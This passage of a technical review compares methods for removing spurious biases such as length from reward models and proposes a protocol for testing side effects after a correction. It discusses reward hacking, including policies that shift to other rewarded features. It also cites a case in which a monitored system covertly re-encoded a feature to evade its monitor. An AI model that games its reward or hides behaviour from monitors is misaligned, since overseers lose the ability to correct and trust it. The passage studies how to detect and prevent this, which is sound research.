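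In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tried to correct for five features together: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of a response's words that also appear in the prompt. They ran 500 benchmark examples through a reward model, found the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with each feature, and fixed the activity of those neurons at its median. The method requires no retraining. It altered 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, and less than 0.1 per cent in the larger FsfairX.

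The results on RewardBench were modest, and both reward models became slightly more biased towards paragraph breaks, a feature that the intervention targeted. Accuracy rose when the better response had more breaks and fell when it had fewer, from 90.7 to 89.6 per cent for GRM and from 75.6 to 74.9 per cent for FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that the interventions for different features interact. They kept the paragraph correction because dropping it slightly lowered all three chat scores of a policy trained with FsfairX.

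The neuron method avoids some of the losses from a length penalty partly because it changes less. When the better response was shorter, the neuron method raised FsfairX's accuracy by 0.1 points, while a simple length penalty raised it by 7 points.

Shinoda and colleagues then trained policies with DPO on pairs that the reward models had chosen, and counted the five features in the policies' responses. This is unusually direct evidence, because none of the 30 works in Lamparth and colleagues' survey reported off-target shifts across a stated list of features. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B with GRM as the reward model. The length curve is Huang and colleagues' calibration method. Feature counts come from MT-Bench and win rates from AlpacaEval.

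| Correction | Length in characters | Paragraph breaks | Exclamation marks | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,323 | 7.8 | 0.42 | 40% | 48% |
| None | 1,538 | 8.6 | 0.50 | 57% | 59% |
| Length penalty | 1,194 | 7.6 | 0.66 | 50% | 62% |
| Length curve | 1,446 | 8.4 | 0.62 | 56% | 60% |
| Neuron method | 1,511 | 7.9 | 0.49 | 57% | 59% |

The length penalty made responses 22 per cent shorter than those from uncorrected DPO, but raised the average number of exclamation marks by about a third. If exclamation marks are spurious, this is harmful substitution when quality is measured by the ordinary win rate, but a contaminated success when it is measured by the length-controlled win rate.

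Among pairs that differed in exclamation marks, GRM chose the response with more of them 68 per cent of the time without a correction and 59 per cent with the length penalty. A developer looking only at this preference data would have expected fewer exclamation marks rather than the rise that occurred.

This is still weak evidence of substitution, because the rise is 0.16 exclamation marks per response, which a few effusive responses could produce, and the paper gives no error bands. With FsfairX, neither length correction increased exclamation marks. The neuron method left most features close to their uncorrected values, so it caused little substitution but also removed little bias. Shinoda and colleagues did not measure confidence or sycophancy.

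### What a guarantee of independence covers

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, treat a text as the product of hidden variables, some of which depend on a known marker of the bias, such as length. They prove that the variables independent of the marker can be recovered, up to an invertible transformation, under two main assumptions: the text determines the hidden variables, and a change in the marker alters the probability of any event that involves the dependent ones. A reward model trained only on the recovered variables ignores the marker.

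A feature that depends on the marker can still be relevant to quality. If longer answers tend to be more complete, the method discards completeness along with length, which risks overcorrection.

A second theorem needs no marker but requires several human judges whose rewards are linear in the hidden variables. Every judge must care about all genuine aspects of quality, and no spurious variable can influence all of the judges. The second condition is hard to meet for the biases that matter most. If all the judges like confident wording, the method will treat confidence as part of quality.

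The experiments used small models and known markers. In one, Ng and colleagues inserted "Yes, you are right." into training responses so that it usually accompanied correct answers, then varied how often it did so in the test data. The method's lowest accuracy was 63 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for an ordinary reward model and about 50 per cent for guessing. In a similar test on shoe reviews, the method's lowest accuracy was 60 per cent and the ordinary model's was 31 per cent. The researchers did not optimise a policy, so the effect on off-target features is unknown.

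### Changing the comparisons

Developers can also change the data so that a superficial feature no longer predicts which response wins. *RRM*, by Liu and colleagues (2025), pairs each prompt with responses written for other prompts and labels the off-topic response as the loser. A short relevant answer then beats a long irrelevant one. Lamparth and colleagues note that the method's guarantee depends on an assumed causal diagram and on the rule that a response to another prompt always loses.

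These added pairs may be too easy to change how a reward model ranks two relevant answers. If relevance alone gives a response a five-point lead, the Bradley-Terry formula already assigns it a 99.3 per cent chance of being preferred, and training on that pair changes the length weight about one seventy-fifth as much as training on an evenly matched pair. The model could therefore learn to reject irrelevant text and still favour the longer of two relevant answers.

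Counterfactual pairs allow a closer comparison because they contain two versions of the same response. Developers label the pair a tie if the versions differ only in style, and label one version the loser if it contains a factual error. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava et al., 2026) uses training examples that serve a similar purpose.

A rewrite often changes more than the intended feature. Suppose that lengthening a response by one standard deviation also lowers its confidence by half a standard deviation. Labelling the two versions a tie teaches the reward model that

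g₁ − 0.5g₂ = 0,

where g₁ and g₂ are its weights on length and confidence. If g₂ is 1, the tie is satisfied when g₁ is 0.5, so the reward model can keep a bias towards length that exactly offsets its dislike of hedging. Fixing both weights at zero takes another kind of rewrite, such as one that changes confidence without changing length. In general, developers need at least as many independent kinds of rewrite as there are spurious features.

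The evidence on side effects after optimisation is thin here as well. It includes the small rise in refusals that Srivastava and colleagues reported.

### Constraining the optimiser

A stronger penalty for moving away from the reference policy limits both wanted and unwanted shifts. When Chen and colleagues raised this penalty (β), responses stayed shorter, but the policy's win score against the starting model fell. A tighter limit on each PPO update worked better, adding about 2.5 points to the win score at a given length. Clipping extreme rewards also helped, but only after careful tuning, and tight clipping hindered learning.

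The KL penalty offers little protection if a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors, the case that *Catastrophic Goodhart* analyses. Suppose a response from the reference policy has a t⁻³ chance of getting an undeserved bonus above t. A policy could match the reference policy except that 1 per cent of its responses get a bonus above 1,000. Its average reward would rise by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. If instead 0.1 per cent of its responses get a bonus above a million, its average reward rises by about 1,500 points, with a KL divergence of 0.03. True quality hardly changes in either case, because nearly all the responses are the same as before.

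The chi-squared divergence, χ², penalises such rare responses far more. It is the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over the reference policy's responses, which is about 100,000 for the first policy and a trillion for the second.

Lamparth and colleagues note that the method in *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, carries a guarantee for the trained policy. One can derive a bound of this general kind from the chi-squared divergence. Standardise the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy and let r be their correlation. True reward then equals r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times an uncorrelated remainder. No policy can lower the average of that remainder by more than √χ², so

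gain in true reward ≥ r · (gain in proxy) − √((1 − r²)χ²).

For a proxy gain of 0.5 standard deviations and χ² = 0.3, true reward must rise by at least 0.21 if r is 0.9, but the bound allows a fall of up to 0.22 if r is 0.5. A constraint on the optimiser therefore works best when the proxy is already good. The constraint also does not make a bad correction safe. In the worked example, removing only the length weight lowers r, which weakens the bound.

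*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) considers the worst case over a set of admissible proxies. This avoids relying entirely on one edited reward, but the protection covers only rewards in the set. Off-target features can also move despite a guarantee on true reward. With χ² = 0.3, a feature's average can shift by up to 0.55 standard deviations, and a shift that large would turn a clean success into a contaminated one.

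Lamparth and colleagues cite one case in which researchers responded to relocation by changing the optimiser. In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) found that a monitored system had covertly re-encoded a feature. They studied a single task and detected the re-encoding by intervening on the feature, which they could do because they already knew what to look for.

### Finding biases that nobody listed

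Automated audits can find more features to check. The audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy described earlier found a preference for triple spaces between words, which few developers would have thought to test for.

Such a preference affects training only if the policy sometimes produces the feature. If a run samples 2,400 responses, a quirk that occurs once in a million responses has about a 0.24 per cent chance of appearing at all. Developers could therefore rank the biases found in an audit by how much each feature varies, and how it covaries with reward, among the policy's responses to the same prompt.

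*Patterning in Practice* (2026), by Wang, Donoway and Murfet, uses susceptibilities to debias reward models. In physics, a susceptibility is the rate at which a measured quantity responds to a small disturbance. Measuring how strongly a model responds to small changes in its training data could help developers find the examples that produce a bias, even when they cannot describe the bias as a simple feature.

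Developers can also start from the trained policies, training a classifier to tell responses written after a correction from those written before it, then examining which features it relies on. In the worked example, average confidence has doubled, but even the best possible classifier would be right only 55 per cent of the time on single responses, so the test takes hundreds of them. It is more informative when it compares responses of equal length to the same prompt. If training with a length-only correction has reached its optimum at the same β, the two policies should be indistinguishable in this comparison. A classifier that can still tell them apart has found a change that length does not explain.

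### A test protocol

The steps below extend the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues by setting acceptable margins in advance and making comparisons at equal KL divergence and equal length.

1. Before training, choose a measure of quality, list the off-target features and state the largest acceptable shift in each. For a length correction, the list should include at least confidence and sycophancy.
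2. Choose two reference policies from different model families. Sample several responses to each prompt and estimate the correction from differences within prompts.
3. Optimise each reference policy against the original reward and against the corrected one, using the same prompts and β. Screen with best-of-N selection, then train with several random seeds. Repeat the comparison at equal KL divergence.
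4. On new prompts, measure quality and every listed feature. Report the differences with error bands that include variation between seeds.
5. Report the standard deviation of rewards within prompts before and after the correction, and the KL divergence that each policy reaches.
6. Repeat with a quarter and a half of the correction. If a partial correction raises quality and the full one lowers it, the full correction is too strong. If every strength lowers quality, rescaling will not fix it.
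7. Compare the off-target features among responses of equal length to the same prompt.

The margins in step 1 matter because Lamparth and colleagues base their threshold for a shift on sampling error, so a small, noisy study has a wide margin and passes easily. A stricter rule would require the whole error band to lie inside the acceptable range, so that imprecise results count as inconclusive.

### What the protocol would report for a length correction

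The linear model can illustrate the output. Policy A is the reference policy from the worked example, whose longer responses are less confident and somewhat better. Policy B's longer responses are more confident and somewhat worse: length has a correlation of 0.5 with confidence and −0.3 with quality. Both policies train with β = 4 on a reward that gives length, confidence and quality a weight of 1 each. The table shows changes relative to training on the original reward, in standard deviations.

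| Reference policy | Share of length weight removed | Confidence, same β | Quality, same β | Confidence, same KL | Quality, same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a quarter | +0.031 | −0.019 | +0.042 | +0.003 |
| A | half | +0.063 | −0.038 | +0.086 | −0.001 |
| A | all | +0.125 | −0.075 | +0.160 | −0.040 |
| B | a quarter | −0.031 | +0.019 | 0.000 | +0.036 |
| B | half | −0.063 | +0.038 | −0.007 | +0.075 |
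| B | all | −0.125 | +0.075 | −0.049 | +0.151 |

For policy A at the same β, every strength of correction causes harmful substitution. At equal KL, removing a quarter of the weight raises quality very slightly, though confidence still rises, while a full correction harms quality. For policy B, the full correction improves quality and brings confidence closer to the reference level. This counts formally as contaminated success, but developers would be glad of it.

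After the full correction, the standard deviation of rewards within prompts falls from 1.61 to 1.41 for policy A and from 1.84 to 1.41 for policy B, which explains why the two sets of columns differ. At equal length and the same β, confidence would be the same before and after the correction, so policy A's rise in confidence would come entirely from writing shorter responses. The developers could use the correction with policy B, and for policy A try correcting confidence as well.

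The smaller effects would be hard to detect. With 1,000 independent responses from each policy, the 95 per cent error band on a difference is about ±0.09 standard deviations. A rise in confidence of 0.125 would be detectable, but a rise of 0.063 or the drop in quality of 0.075 would not. Variation between training runs widens the band. It adds a band of about 1.7 times the standard deviation between seeds with four seeds per setting, and about 0.9 times with ten.

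### Cost and coverage

The full protocol requires 32 training runs, compared with 12 in the GRPO experiment. The 32 runs cover every combination of two reference policies, four rewards (the original and three strengths of correction) and four seeds. The runs at equal KL add up to 24 more.

Best-of-N selection can reduce the number of policies developers need to train when testing length penalties. If two reference policies each generate 64 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, the reward model needs to score the 128,000 responses only once. Developers can then subtract different length penalties from the scores and reselect the best responses with almost no extra computation. They still have to train some policies, because best-of-N ignores the scale of the reward, but they can limit those runs to the penalty strengths that look promising.

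A pass applies only to the features on the list, even when a correction targets several biases. Measuring only length, confidence and sycophancy would have missed the rise in exclamation marks, and would also miss fabricated quotations. A pass is also limited to the reference policies, prompts and amount of training tested, because the correlations that drive substitution can differ under other conditions.

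Repeated use weakens the panel too. If developers keep revising a correction until it passes, they select for corrections whose side effects the panel doesn't measure. Holding back some features for a final test would help, as would adding newly discovered biases between rounds.
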